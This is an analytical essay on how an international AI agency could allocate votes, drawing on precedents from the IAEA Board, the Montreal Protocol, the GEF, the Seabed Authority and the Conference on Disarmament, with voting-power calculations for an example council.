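Inspectors could verify the production of leading chips fairly easily, because so few factories make them. Inspectors would still have to decide whether a factory's output counts for the host country or the owner's home country. Liu and Turobov link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. If the host country gets the votes, new TSMC factories in Arizona would move some of Taiwan's votes to the United States.

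The producers also have some reason to vote against a strict compute limit, because it would reduce their sales. All four depend on the United States for military support, and China would probably treat them as an American bloc.

Taiwan's status makes this option harder still. Beijing claims the island, most governments do not recognize it as a state, and it has no seat at the UN. Even trade statistics avoid naming it. World Trade Atlas shows the largest exporter of integrated circuits in 2024, with 23.9%, as "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), a category that mostly means Taiwan. A treaty could deal with its votes in three ways:

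- It could leave Taiwan out. The place that makes nearly all leading AI chips would then have no votes, and South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain.
- It could credit Taiwan's production to China. Beijing would receive votes for factories it does not control, which neither Taipei nor Washington would accept.
- It could admit Taiwan as something other than a state. The WTO did this in January 2002, when Taiwan joined as a separate customs territory a few weeks after China.

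Taiwan's WTO membership is a weak precedent for giving it a vote weighted by chip production. China accepted Taiwan as one member among more than 140, each with one vote, in an organization that almost never votes, but production weights could give Taiwan the largest share of any member. The IAEA is a more realistic model. It stopped recognizing Taiwan's government in 1971 but still inspects nuclear sites there, so an AI agency could similarly monitor Taiwan's chip factories without giving it a vote. This would provide the information the agency needs but defeat the purpose of weighting votes by production.

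### Votes for investing

In 2025, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) warns that Chinese state-backed funds complicate the comparison. It also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and China's major technology companies about $102 billion, a ratio of only about 7.5 to one. Company accounts could verify some of this spending, but governments would have to agree on how to count subsidies, secret military budgets and foreign money. If votes depended on the investor's nationality, for example, a Gulf state could gain votes by buying shares in an American developer.

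These problems largely disappear if the agency runs a project of its own and counts only money that members put into it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes this for AGI, by which it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The design draws heavily on Intelsat, and voting shares would follow equity:

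| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, which can buy shares in stages | 23% |

Only countries would vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could block a major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one. China could join as an ordinary investor, but it couldn't block a major decision alone even if it bought the whole 23%. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more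 likely, but would let Taiwan join later as "Chinese Taipei".

The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, without the founders' separate agreement. This could remove the main check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the voting equity. The United States could then pass major decisions alone, unless the treaty measured the two-thirds against all equity.

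Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the project's computing capacity would be outside American territory, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. Each founder would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the model, and unlocking it would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures might constrain the United States more than its voting share does, though it would have to agree to them first. Forethought says the specifics are almost certainly wrong.

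Weighting votes by equity suits a joint project because members vote on money they stand to lose. But this project would also act as a regulator, since members would promise not to train models above a certain size outside the project without its permission. The largest shareholders would have the most votes on whether to allow competition with their own investment.

### Rewarding states for what the agency restrains

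Weighting votes by compute would give states more influence over the agency for building the data centers it is meant to restrain, but this incentive would probably be too small to matter much by itself. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, a country would need about 200,000 more to raise its share from 1% to 2%. At $30,000 each, these would cost about $6 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Companies already spend far more than that for profit, and few governments would spend as much for one percentage point of the vote. The larger problem is that weighting votes by compute would give the most control to the state that the agency most needs to restrain.

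Basing votes on a fixed year's figures would remove the reward for new purchases, provided that year was already past when negotiations began. It would not change A's control, and the figures would quickly become outdated. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, the chips counted in the base year will make up only about a sixth of it after two years. Countries would also bargain over which year to use, because an earlier one would favor China and a later one the United States.

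An agency could reward restraint directly by giving states votes for contributing to safety. It could count incident reports, money spent on safety research, or computing time given to independent evaluators. But much safety research also makes models more useful, and a state could file many trivial reports. Someone would have to judge the quality of contributions, and would in effect decide how many votes each state received. The rule that only verified compute earns votes is a cruder version of the same idea, but inspectors can apply it with much less discretion.

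A cap limits the largest member's control, as Intelsat's 40% limit did, but its effect depends on what happens to the surplus votes. If the treaty limits A to 40 votes and cancels the other 35, A still has 40 of the remaining 65, or 62%, and can win any simple-majority vote alone. If the treaty instead redistributes the 35 votes in proportion to compute, A has 40%, B has 36% and each smaller member has 2.4%. A then needs B or five smaller members for a simple majority. At a two-thirds threshold, however, A and B can pass anything together and nothing can pass without both, so the cap would mainly increase B's power.

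Basic votes give the smaller members more protection. Under the International Energy Agency's original formula, each member of the example council would have three general votes, and the members would share another 100 in proportion to their compute. A would have 78 of the 136 combined votes, B 18 and each smaller member four. A proposal would need A and at least five other members, as in 1,486 patterns (36.3%). A would keep its veto but could no longer act alone. B would have no more power than the smallest member, despite having 15 times as much compute, so China would have little reason to accept this version. B would gain a veto only if the threshold for combined votes rose from 60% to above about 87%. A proposal would then need A, B and at least six of the smaller members, and only 9.4% of patterns would pass.

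## Council seats reserved for technologically advanced states

The states that designed the IAEA in the 1950s also considered weighting votes by the nuclear material and other help each state supplied. They dropped the idea largely because such different contributions were hard to compare, according to Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the negotiations for the US government (*Atoms for Peace*, 1957). The negotiators also rejected permanent seats for the leading nuclear states because nobody could write criteria that would hold for decades. Instead, they reserved council seats for whichever states were most advanced at any given time and gave every council member one vote.

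### How the IAEA fills its Board

Article VI of the IAEA Statute sets out three steps for filling the 35 seats on the Board of Governors:

1. At least 60 days before the yearly General Conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of uranium and similar materials.
2. The Board then looks at eight regions: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten comes from a region, it adds that region's most advanced member. This brings the designated seats to 13.
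3. The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Twenty of these seats belong to particular regions, and two move between regions.

Elected members serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. The Conference chooses 11 each year, and those chosen in September 2025 included Belgium, Niger and Saudi Arabia (IAEA, 2025). A designated seat lasts only one year, but the Board can renew it without limit.

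Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the 13 designated members need five others to pass them if all 35 members vote. Together they could block a budget, which needs two-thirds, but no designated member has a veto. Designated members sit on the Board every year, while the other 167 or so IAEA members share 22 seats and each serve about one year in eight on average. Over time, a designated state therefore casts seven or eight times as many Board votes as the average state without a designated seat.

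### How states bargained over the seats

The United States and seven other states wrote the first full draft of the IAEA's Statute in 1955. They proposed a Board of 16, with five seats for the main contributors of nuclear material and technical help and five for other producers, leaving six for elected members. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) uses the agency's archives to trace the reaction. Denmark objected to "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority should have to prove it. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers.

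In 1956 a group of 12 states, including India and the Soviet Union, agreed on a 23-member Board that guaranteed a designated seat to the most advanced state in each region. India gained the seat for South Asia, and its delegate accepted the article as a compromise at the conference that adopted the Statute. The regional rule probably helped win over the larger developing states by giving some of them the same lasting seat as the nuclear powers. Smaller states had less reason to be satisfied. A proposal to guarantee two elected seats to Africa and the Middle East failed by a vote of 26 to 26, and the conference then approved the whole article by 71 votes to 1.

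Members have since changed the Board's size three times and agreed on a fourth change that has not taken effect.

| Board | Total seats | Designated seats | Designated share | Share of IAEA members with a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 23 | 13 | 57% | 38% |
| 1963 | 25 | 13 | 52% | 33% |
| 1973 | 34 | 12 | 35% | 33% |
| Since 1984 | 35 | 13 | 37% | 19% in 2025 |
| 1999 enlargement, not in force | 43 | 18 | 42% | 24% at 2025 membership |

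The 1963 enlargement of the Board originated in 1957, when the General Conference did not elect a second candidate from Africa and the Middle East. Some governments believed an unwritten agreement had promised the region a second elected seat. In 1961 the Conference approved two more elected seats and wrote the region's share into the Statute, but at the same meeting it again failed to elect an African state. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership".

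The next enlargement followed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which gave the IAEA many more inspections. Pakistan suggested permanent seats for the states with nuclear weapons but found little support. The Soviet Union, which wanted a smaller Board than Western governments did, lost the vote 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, but stayed in the agency. Until then, designated members had made up a majority of the Board, although three of them held seats for suppliers of uranium or technical help and could not hold them two years in a row. After 1973, designated members made up about a third of the Board, and the leading nuclear states accepted this.

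China joined the IAEA in 1984. That year the Board agreed without discussion to raise the number of most advanced members from nine to ten, and China has held a designated seat ever since. By then, African and Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. This suggests that members can quickly add a seat for a new power if no existing member loses one, but struggle to agree on how to divide the remaining seats.

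IAEA members finally agreed on more seats in 1999, but the agency is still urging governments to accept the change. The amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of all members, and that number rises as more states join. By 2025, 68 had accepted it and 120 were needed. Only eight of the 68 had accepted since 2017, and at that rate reaching 120 would take about another 50 years. An AI treaty could keep the threshold from rising by counting acceptances against the membership on the day the plenary adopts an amendment.

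The enlargement also requires 90% of those voting in the General Conference to confirm a list that places every member in a region. No such list has been adopted, partly because Arab governments have opposed putting Israel in their region before a peace settlement. The regional groups decide whom to admit, and a state that belongs to none cannot be elected to the Board. Kazakhstan tried to join one for three decades, and the Far East group admitted it only after Kazakhstan threatened to run against the Philippines for a seat in 2025. Mayhew counts 12 states that still have no region. An AI treaty that reserves seats by region should therefore assign each state to a region when it joins.

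### Who decides which states are most advanced

The outgoing Board makes this decision, so designated members vote on whether to renew their own seats. The Statute gives no method for measuring how advanced a state is. Three experts devised a scoring system in 1989, which appears in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995). They gave each state a mark of up to 7 in seven fields and multiplied each mark by a weight:

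| Field | Weight |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power and industry | 7 |
| Making and reprocessing nuclear fuel | 7 |
| Safety and radiation protection | 5 |
| Research | 5 |
| International cooperation | 3 |
| Medicine, farming and other uses | 3 |
| Uranium production | 1 |

A perfect score would be 217. The experts gave uranium production the lowest weight, although it is the only activity the Statute mentions by name. They also warned against treating small differences in score as meaningful.

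In 1995 members could not agree on this system or on a rival proposal from the Philippines. They decided to keep naming designated members in alphabetical order, which avoids ranking them. Another group of experts later drew up a longer list of indicators, including reactors, patents and research budgets, which the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces. They still could not agree on how much each indicator should count. The Board's chairman doubted that agreement on weights was necessary or even possible.

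Vague criteria let the Board consider politics when it designates members. In 1977 it gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which was then under apartheid but had much more advanced nuclear technology. Russia, by contrast, has kept its seat since invading Ukraine in 2022. When the Board made its designations in June 2026, the European Union (2026) protested that a designated member was violating another state's territory, but acknowledged that the decision followed Article VI.

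The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also takes technical or economic importance into account, but it fills all 36 seats on its council by election. Its plenary elects 11 states of chief importance in air transport, 12 that contribute most to air navigation and 13 to represent the world's regions. In 2022 Russia sought one of the first 11 seats and received 80 votes, six short of the number it needed. It failed again in 2025.

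The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a 41-member Executive Council. Sixteen of the seats, divided among the regions, are expected to go to states with large chemical industries, as measured by published data. This test is clearer than the IAEA's, but it applies only "as a rule", and the plenary still elects the members, with Russia losing its seat in 2023.

The three cases suggest that designation protects a powerful state better than election does. An AI power would want that protection in case other members tried to remove it during a dispute. Those members might also benefit, because a government that loses its seat has less reason to cooperate with inspectors. But the Board's choice of Egypt in 1977 shows that designation by other states does not guarantee a seat. A treaty could offer more certainty by naming the states with reserved seats or by giving a seat to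 any member above a fixed, measurable level.

### When the Board votes on a hard case

Under this system, the Board found in September 2005 and again in June 2025 that Iran had not complied with its obligations. In November 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the Board demanded information about those sites and Iran's enriched uranium.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote | Yes votes as a share of those voting yes or no | Yes votes as a share of the Board |
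|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 96% | 63% |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 86% | 54% |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 86% | 54% |

Russia and China abstained in 2005 but voted against both 2025 resolutions, which passed anyway. Either country could have blocked these resolutions on a council where the great powers have vetoes, such as the UN Security Council, to which the Board referred Iran in 2006. All three resolutions would have passed with a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, but none would have passed if the Statute had required two-thirds of the whole Board, or 24 votes.

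These votes are weaker evidence of how the Board would treat its own leading members. None of the six states it has found in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) had a designated seat at the time. The NPT does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, so they have less to fear from such findings. States with reserved seats at an AI agency would have more to fear, because most of the data centers it needed to inspect would belong to them.

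In September 2022, the IAEA Board told Russia, a designated member, to stop its actions at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces had seized. The resolution passed by 26 votes to 2, with seven abstentions, and Russia kept the plant. The Board's rules let it condemn a designated member, but it could not make that member comply.

### Which states would qualify for seats in an AI agency

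The criterion would largely determine which states joined the United States and China on the council. The table gives a rough judgment of the candidates.

| Criterion | Clearest candidates | Others with a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute inside the country | United States, China | India, Japan, Gulf states, large European states | A huge gap between second and third place |
| Production of advanced chips and the machines to make them | South Korea, Netherlands, Japan, United States | China, Taiwan | Taiwan would probably not be a member state |
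| Leading AI developers | United States, China | Britain, France, Canada, South Korea, Israel | Google owns Britain's best-known AI laboratory |
| Ability to test advanced models for danger | United States, Britain | China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France | Governments keep some of this work secret |

Ranking states by compute, as the IAEA ranks them by nuclear technology, would hide the gap between the leaders and the rest. India might receive the same privilege as the United States despite having a tiny fraction of its compute. Below the top two, small measurement errors could decide who got a seat. In the example council, the ten smaller members have equal compute, so the agency would have no basis for choosing among them.

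A fixed cutoff would avoid this. If any member with at least 5% of verified compute on its territory received a seat, only the two AI powers would qualify today. A 10% cutoff would risk excluding China, which recent estimates put at about that level. Drafters would have to set the council's size separately, since the number of qualifying states could change.

The IAEA's regional rule could give a lasting seat to states with little compute, such as South Africa or Brazil, and this could make the agency more acceptable to developing countries. But the IAEA's regions fit AI badly. India and the Gulf states would compete for the same regional seat, as would Israel if it could join their region. China, Japan and South Korea are all in the Far East, so if China qualified by its compute, the regional rule would not give Japan or South Korea a seat, despite their importance to chipmaking. A treaty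 could reserve a few separate seats for chip producers or let them run for election.

### A draft treaty with five fixed seats

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a draft treaty with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain). The plenary elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with fair regional representation. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

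The fixed list avoids arguments over how to measure advancement. It also gives Russia a permanent seat despite its small share of compute, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have to seek election. The IAEA's founders rejected permanent seats because they expected technical leadership to change, and it could change even faster in AI. The stronger argument for these five states is political, because a treaty restricting AI worldwide would be easier to enforce if the main military powers took part in its decisions.

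Most decisions need a majority. This includes approving a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site because another state suspects a violation. Appointing or dismissing the director-general requires a two-thirds majority. The director-general can temporarily tighten some limits in an emergency. When the council considers whether to keep these changes, members first seek consensus, then vote if they have not reached it after 24 hours.

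If all 15 members vote, eight of the ten elected members could approve an inspection of an American or Chinese data center even if all five permanent members voted against it. The ten elected members could also appoint the director-general on their own. The draft requires ten members for a quorum but doesn't specify whether approving an inspection takes a majority of the whole council or of those voting. If it means those voting, six votes would be enough when only ten members attend and nobody abstains. The treaty should specify which majority applies, because inspectors would be entering secret facilities.

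### A seven-seat example council

The same problem arises in a smaller version of the example council, where A and B have reserved seats, the ten smaller members elect five of their number in rotation, and each council member has one vote. The seven council members together host 95% of the world's compute. If proposals pass by simple majority, four elected members with a combined 4% of the world's compute can order A and B to halt work.

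If members vote independently, every member of this council is critical in 31% of voting patterns. A and B have this power all the time, while each smaller state has it only half the time, for an average of about 16%. The reserved seats therefore give A and B twice as much voting power over time as a smaller state, though either can still be outvoted. On the original 12-member council with a simple majority, every state was critical in 22.6% of voting patterns.

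| Votes needed | Elected members needed if A and B oppose | Elected members needed if A and B agree | No votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | Cannot pass | 4 | 2 |

If a proposal needs five votes to pass, the elected members can still outvote A and B if they all agree. If it needs six, they must have the support of at least one AI power, but any two members can block a proposal, even if both are small states. A smaller council also makes it easier to win votes with offers of chips or cloud access, because under a simple majority A needs only three other supporters, compared with six on the original council.

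The United States and China would have little reason to accept these terms for orders to halt work, because a guaranteed seat would let them argue against such an order but not stop it.

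## Requiring two majorities at once

A treaty can protect powerful states more than a reserved seat would, without giving them extra votes. Under a double majority, a proposal must win two counts, for example by gaining the support of most member states and of states that together hold most of the compute. Small states can control one count and powerful states the other, so each group needs some support from the other to pass a proposal. Governments have mostly used this rule as a compromise between rich states, which wanted votes weighted by money, and developing states, which wanted equal votes.

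### How the Montreal Protocol changed its rule

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits through "adjustments", which bind even the parties that voted against them. The parties may vote only as a last resort, after trying to reach consensus, according to the text that Japan's economy ministry, METI, reproduces. Under the original rule, an adjustment needed support from two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrial countries used most of these chemicals, so developing countries could not outvote them as a group.

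The Montreal Protocol was harder to weaken than to strengthen. Its 1987 text (EUR-Lex, *Montreal Protocol*) scheduled a cut to 50% of 1986 levels, which would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. An AI treaty could schedule compute limits in the same way. On the example council, member A has 75% of the compute but would still need seven other members to cancel a scheduled limit. If the council deadlocked, the limit would take effect.

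In 1990 the parties met in London and dropped the consumption test. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) kept the overall two-thirds requirement but also required a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. To count as developing under this rule, a country also had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. These countries could delay their cuts by ten years, and a new Multilateral Fund would help pay for the cuts.

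China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The new voting rule can't fully explain why they joined, because the amendment also brought the money and the delay, and the Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. But the rule did give developing countries the power to block an adjustment, even if they used very little of the chemicals being restricted.

The change had a different effect on the United States, the largest national consumer. Under the 1987 rule its influence grew with its consumption, but after 1990 it had one vote among the industrial countries, like Norway or New Zealand. Requiring a majority of that group still gave it some protection, since other industrial countries faced similar costs. A group majority protects a state only as far as the rest of its group shares its interests, so it would probably protect the two AI powers less if they shared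 a group, because they are rivals.

### Two funds that decide without voting

The Multilateral Fund's executive committee has 14 members, seven from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. When all 14 vote, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any five members can therefore block it, and so can any four from the same group.

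The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, has a similar rule with different counts. It began in 1991 as a World Bank pilot program. Developing countries wanted decisions made more democratically, and a 1994 reform replaced a system that allotted votes by shares in the Bank's capital, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025). The GEF's council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

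Under GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), any council member can demand a formal vote if consensus looks out of reach. A proposal then needs the support of 60% of all participating countries, and its supporters must also have provided 60% of all contributions. GEF's *Organization* lists 186 participants, so 112 must vote in favor. Either 75 countries or donors who gave just over 40% of the money can stop a proposal. Both 60% thresholds are shares of the total, not of the votes cast, so an abstention counts as a no.

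A GEF council member who represents several countries may cast each country's vote separately, whereas an IMF director has to cast the votes of all the countries they represent, such as Belgium and Armenia, together. A GEF donor's influence depends on everything it has contributed since the start, which makes it expensive to buy influence just before a disputed vote. The drawback is that a donor that stops paying loses influence only gradually, as other donors' payments add up.

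Neither fund seems to have needed its voting rule. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit 2004) found that the GEF had not taken a formal vote since its 1994 reform and that the Multilateral Fund had also worked by consensus. The GEF's evaluation office still describes all council decisions as made by consensus (GEF IEO, *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*).

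A voting rule can affect bargaining even if no vote is held. Jakobeit cites the political scientist Ngaire Woods, who argued that GEF members privately estimate how a vote would go and shape the consensus to fit. If so, donors have to offer developing countries enough to win a majority of states, and developing countries have to keep the main donors content. Jakobeit wrote for the German development ministry, which wanted a double majority for some World Bank decisions, but he also described limits to the rule's effect. Donors still decided how much money to give, and some developing countries lacked the expertise to influence a debate.

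The absence of votes at the GEF is weak evidence that the double majority itself produces agreement. The IMF and the World Bank also rarely vote, although their voting weights favor rich states. GEF members may avoid formal votes simply because the procedure is cumbersome.

The GEF's records do show the United States and China objecting to projects that the council then approved. In June 2020 both opposed parts of a $645 million package of projects. Footnotes in GEF's *Summary of the Chair* (2020) for that meeting show that the United States did not join decisions on several projects, including two in China, and that China did not join the decision on a wildlife program that included Bhutan. China objected because it claimed the land around one of Bhutan's sanctuaries, and most council members sided with Bhutan, according to an Indian newspaper report, The Tribune's *Now China opens new border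 dispute with Bhutan*. The council approved the whole package. In December the United States opposed more projects, including six in China, and the council approved those as well (GEF's *Summary of the Chair* (2020) for December).

Neither country could have blocked these projects alone in a formal vote, which may explain why both settled for a footnote. They also gave up little, because the council was funding projects in other countries or, in the American case, projects that US policy required the government to oppose. A footnote would not satisfy a government whose leading AI developer had just been ordered to stop work.

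### The Seabed Authority and the United States

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, shows that group majorities may not be enough to bring in a great power. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for the Authority, and a 1994 agreement revised its voting rules to meet objections from industrial countries. Its council has 36 seats. Forethought describes four groups, or chambers:

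- four of the largest consumers of the minerals found on the seabed;
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining;
- four exporters of the same minerals;
- the developing states among the holders of the other 24 seats.

Important decisions need the support of two-thirds of the council, and they fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. A tie within a chamber does not block a proposal. Since three of the chambers have only four members, three states can block a proposal that the other 33 support.

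The 1994 agreement also reserved a seat among the consumers for the United States, as the country with the largest economy when the convention took effect. The United States could have blocked most decisions with the help of two other large consumers, and could have blocked decisions on sharing out mining revenue by itself, because those require consensus. Yet it has never joined. The Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved it. Opponents there also objected to paying royalties to an international body and to giving up American freedom of action. Forethought's explanation, that Washington wanted weighted votes, is therefore too simple.

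The United States also had an alternative to joining, because a 1980 law lets it license its own companies to mine the deep seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up those permits. An AI power has an even better alternative, since its developers already operate at home without needing foreign permission. A well-designed double majority could remove one objection to an agency, but it can't give an AI power a reason to join.

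### Double majorities on the example council

The simplest version for AI would require a majority of members and a majority of compute, much like the Protocol's 1987 rule. On the example council, A has 75% of the compute, so no proposal can pass without A's vote, but A still needs six other members to reach a majority of members. B's 15% never changes the result of the compute count, so B has no more power than a member with 1%.

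A second version would follow the Protocol's 1990 rule. A proposal would need two-thirds of all members, a majority of the AI powers and a majority of the other ten. A majority of two is two, so both A and B would have to agree, along with at least six of the ten. Those eight members are two-thirds of the council, so any proposal that wins both majorities also meets the two-thirds requirement.

The table compares these versions with two alternatives. The last three columns give each member's Banzhaf measure.

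| Rule | Who has to agree | Patterns that pass | A | B | Each smaller member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 members and over 50% of compute | A and six others | 1,024 (25%) | 50% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 7 members and over 85% of compute | A, B and five others | 638 (15.6%) | 31.2% | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| 8 members and a majority of each group | A, B and six others | 386 (9.4%) | 18.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| 8 members, with no majority against in either group | A and B with six others, or one of them with seven | 738 (18.0%) | 18.8% | 18.8% | 14.4% |

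China would have good reason to reject the first rule. The United States could stop any order against its own developers and could join with six smaller states to halt work in China. China could protect itself only by keeping five smaller states on its side.

Raising the compute threshold above 85% gives B a veto, but a small measurement error could remove that veto. China's real share is about 10%, so the threshold would have to be above 90% to give China a veto. The two powers would then need the support of other states with compute to pass anything, and those states could withhold it until they got large concessions.

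The 1990-style rule avoids this problem because it depends on which states belong to each group, not on their exact shares. It gives both AI powers a veto and passes the fewest patterns of the four, but it is much less likely than unanimity to produce deadlock. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, this rule would pass it about 90% of the time, compared with 54% under unanimity. Either power could still stop an order against itself, whatever the other 11 members thought of the danger.

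The last row uses the Seabed Authority's test. A no vote from one AI power would only tie its group, so neither power could block a proposal alone, but the two could block it together. The test barely reduces the council's capacity to act. Of the 794 voting patterns that pass under a plain two-thirds rule, it blocks only the 56 in which both A and B are opposed. The rule would suit inspections and technical standards, where a joint American and Chinese objection might signal a real flaw in the proposal. For orders to halt work, each power would notice that the other could join the smaller members to outvote it.

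Drafters also have to decide how to treat abstentions and absences within a group of two. The Montreal Protocol counts only parties present and voting. Under that wording, if B abstained or stayed away, A's vote alone would be a majority of the AI powers, so B would have to vote no to use its veto. If the treaty required a majority of all members of the group, B could block a proposal by staying away.

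### Drawing the groups

As with reserved seats, a treaty could name the members of the AI-power group or admit any state above a compute cutoff. Unlike a fixed list, a cutoff would let a third state join if it caught up, but adding that state would change the power of the first two.

If C, one of the ten smaller members, joins the AI-power group, two votes make a majority of the three, so C can join B to outvote A or join A to outvote B. With eight votes needed overall and a majority required in each group, 646 voting patterns (15.8%) pass, and no member has a veto. The United States could therefore sell chips to a friendly Gulf state to help it past the cutoff, then outvote China within the group. China would probably insist on unanimity among the AI powers to prevent this, but every state that joined the group would then gain a veto.

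Someone also has to decide when a state has changed groups. If the plenary decided, smaller states could move their friends into the AI-power group and outvote its original members. The AI powers would have reason to keep others out. An automatic test would make both tactics harder, but it would give inspectors' measurements great political importance.

Under the Montreal Protocol, China, South Korea and Singapore are still classified as developing countries, long after growing rich. Malta and Romania left the developing group, but at their own request, around the time they joined the European Union. States rarely volunteer to give up lighter duties, so an AI treaty should set a date for reviewing every state's group. The GEF avoids much of this problem because its formal votes count both countries and contributions. As a country contributes more, its voting weight rises without reclassification.

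Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other advanced states would be a small minority in a group of "all other members". Developing states could outvote them, even on rules for the chips they make. Giving the advanced states their own group would fix this but could make deadlock much more likely. Suppose four of the ten smaller members form an advanced group, leaving six in the last group. If a proposal needs a majority in all three groups, only 110 voting patterns (2.7%) pass it, and any two of the four advanced states can block it.

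A third group obstructs decisions far less under the Seabed Authority's test. If a proposal passes with eight votes unless a majority of any group opposes it, 686 voting patterns pass (16.7%), and it takes three of the four advanced states to block. A drafter can therefore protect several kinds of state without paralyzing the council, provided that neither AI power insists on its own veto.

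## Consensus rules and deadlock in disarmament talks

Members of the Multilateral Fund and the GEF seek consensus first but can vote if that fails. Most disarmament negotiators cannot. Their record is relevant to an AI agency because a consensus rule would give both AI powers a veto without singling them out in the treaty, but it would also give every other member a veto.

### How a meeting reaches consensus

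The chair has to judge when a text is ready. Chairs consult delegations privately, revise the draft and try to learn who would block it. At the formal meeting, the chair presents the text and declares it adopted if no one objects. A delegation that lets the text pass can still put its reservations on the record afterward. NATO often seeks consensus in writing. Its staff circulate a draft with a deadline, and the draft takes effect unless an ally objects, or "breaks silence", before then.

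Many blocks happen without a formal objection, because the chair expects one and withdraws the text. Occasionally a chair overrides an objection. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared an agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection and said that consensus did not mean unanimity. A treaty that requires consensus should therefore define it, or the chair may decide whether one objection is enough to block a decision.

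Consensus often applies to procedure too. Before delegates can discuss a subject, they have to adopt an agenda, set a timetable, choose chairs and decide who may attend. If each of these steps needs consensus, a state can stop a negotiation without opposing its purpose.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including all nine states with nuclear weapons. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and drafted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not negotiated a treaty since. Its members must agree on a program of work every year, and any program not carried out by the end of the year lapses.

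For much of the decade after 1998, the main dispute was between China and the United States. China wanted talks on weapons in space alongside talks on a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons), and the United States refused. On May 29, 2009, the Conference adopted a program of work by consensus, after what UN Geneva's *Adoption of the Programme of Work of the Conference on Disarmament* (2009) describes as over ten years of efforts to resume substantive work. The program provided for four working groups, one of which would negotiate the fissile material ban.

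The groups never met, because members also needed consensus on who would chair them and when. Pakistan argued that the chairs had to be neutral. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, Pakistan wanted to exclude the five recognized nuclear powers, states outside the NPT, members of military alliances and countries under another state's nuclear protection. This would have ruled out every NATO member, Japan, Australia and Pakistan. According to UN Geneva (2009), Japan complained that the Conference could not carry out its own consensus decision, and Britain complained that the obstruction concerned a practical matter rather than a policy. Reaching Critical Will's *CD unable to implement its programme of work this year* (2009) reported that the Conference's president had given up for the year by the end of August.

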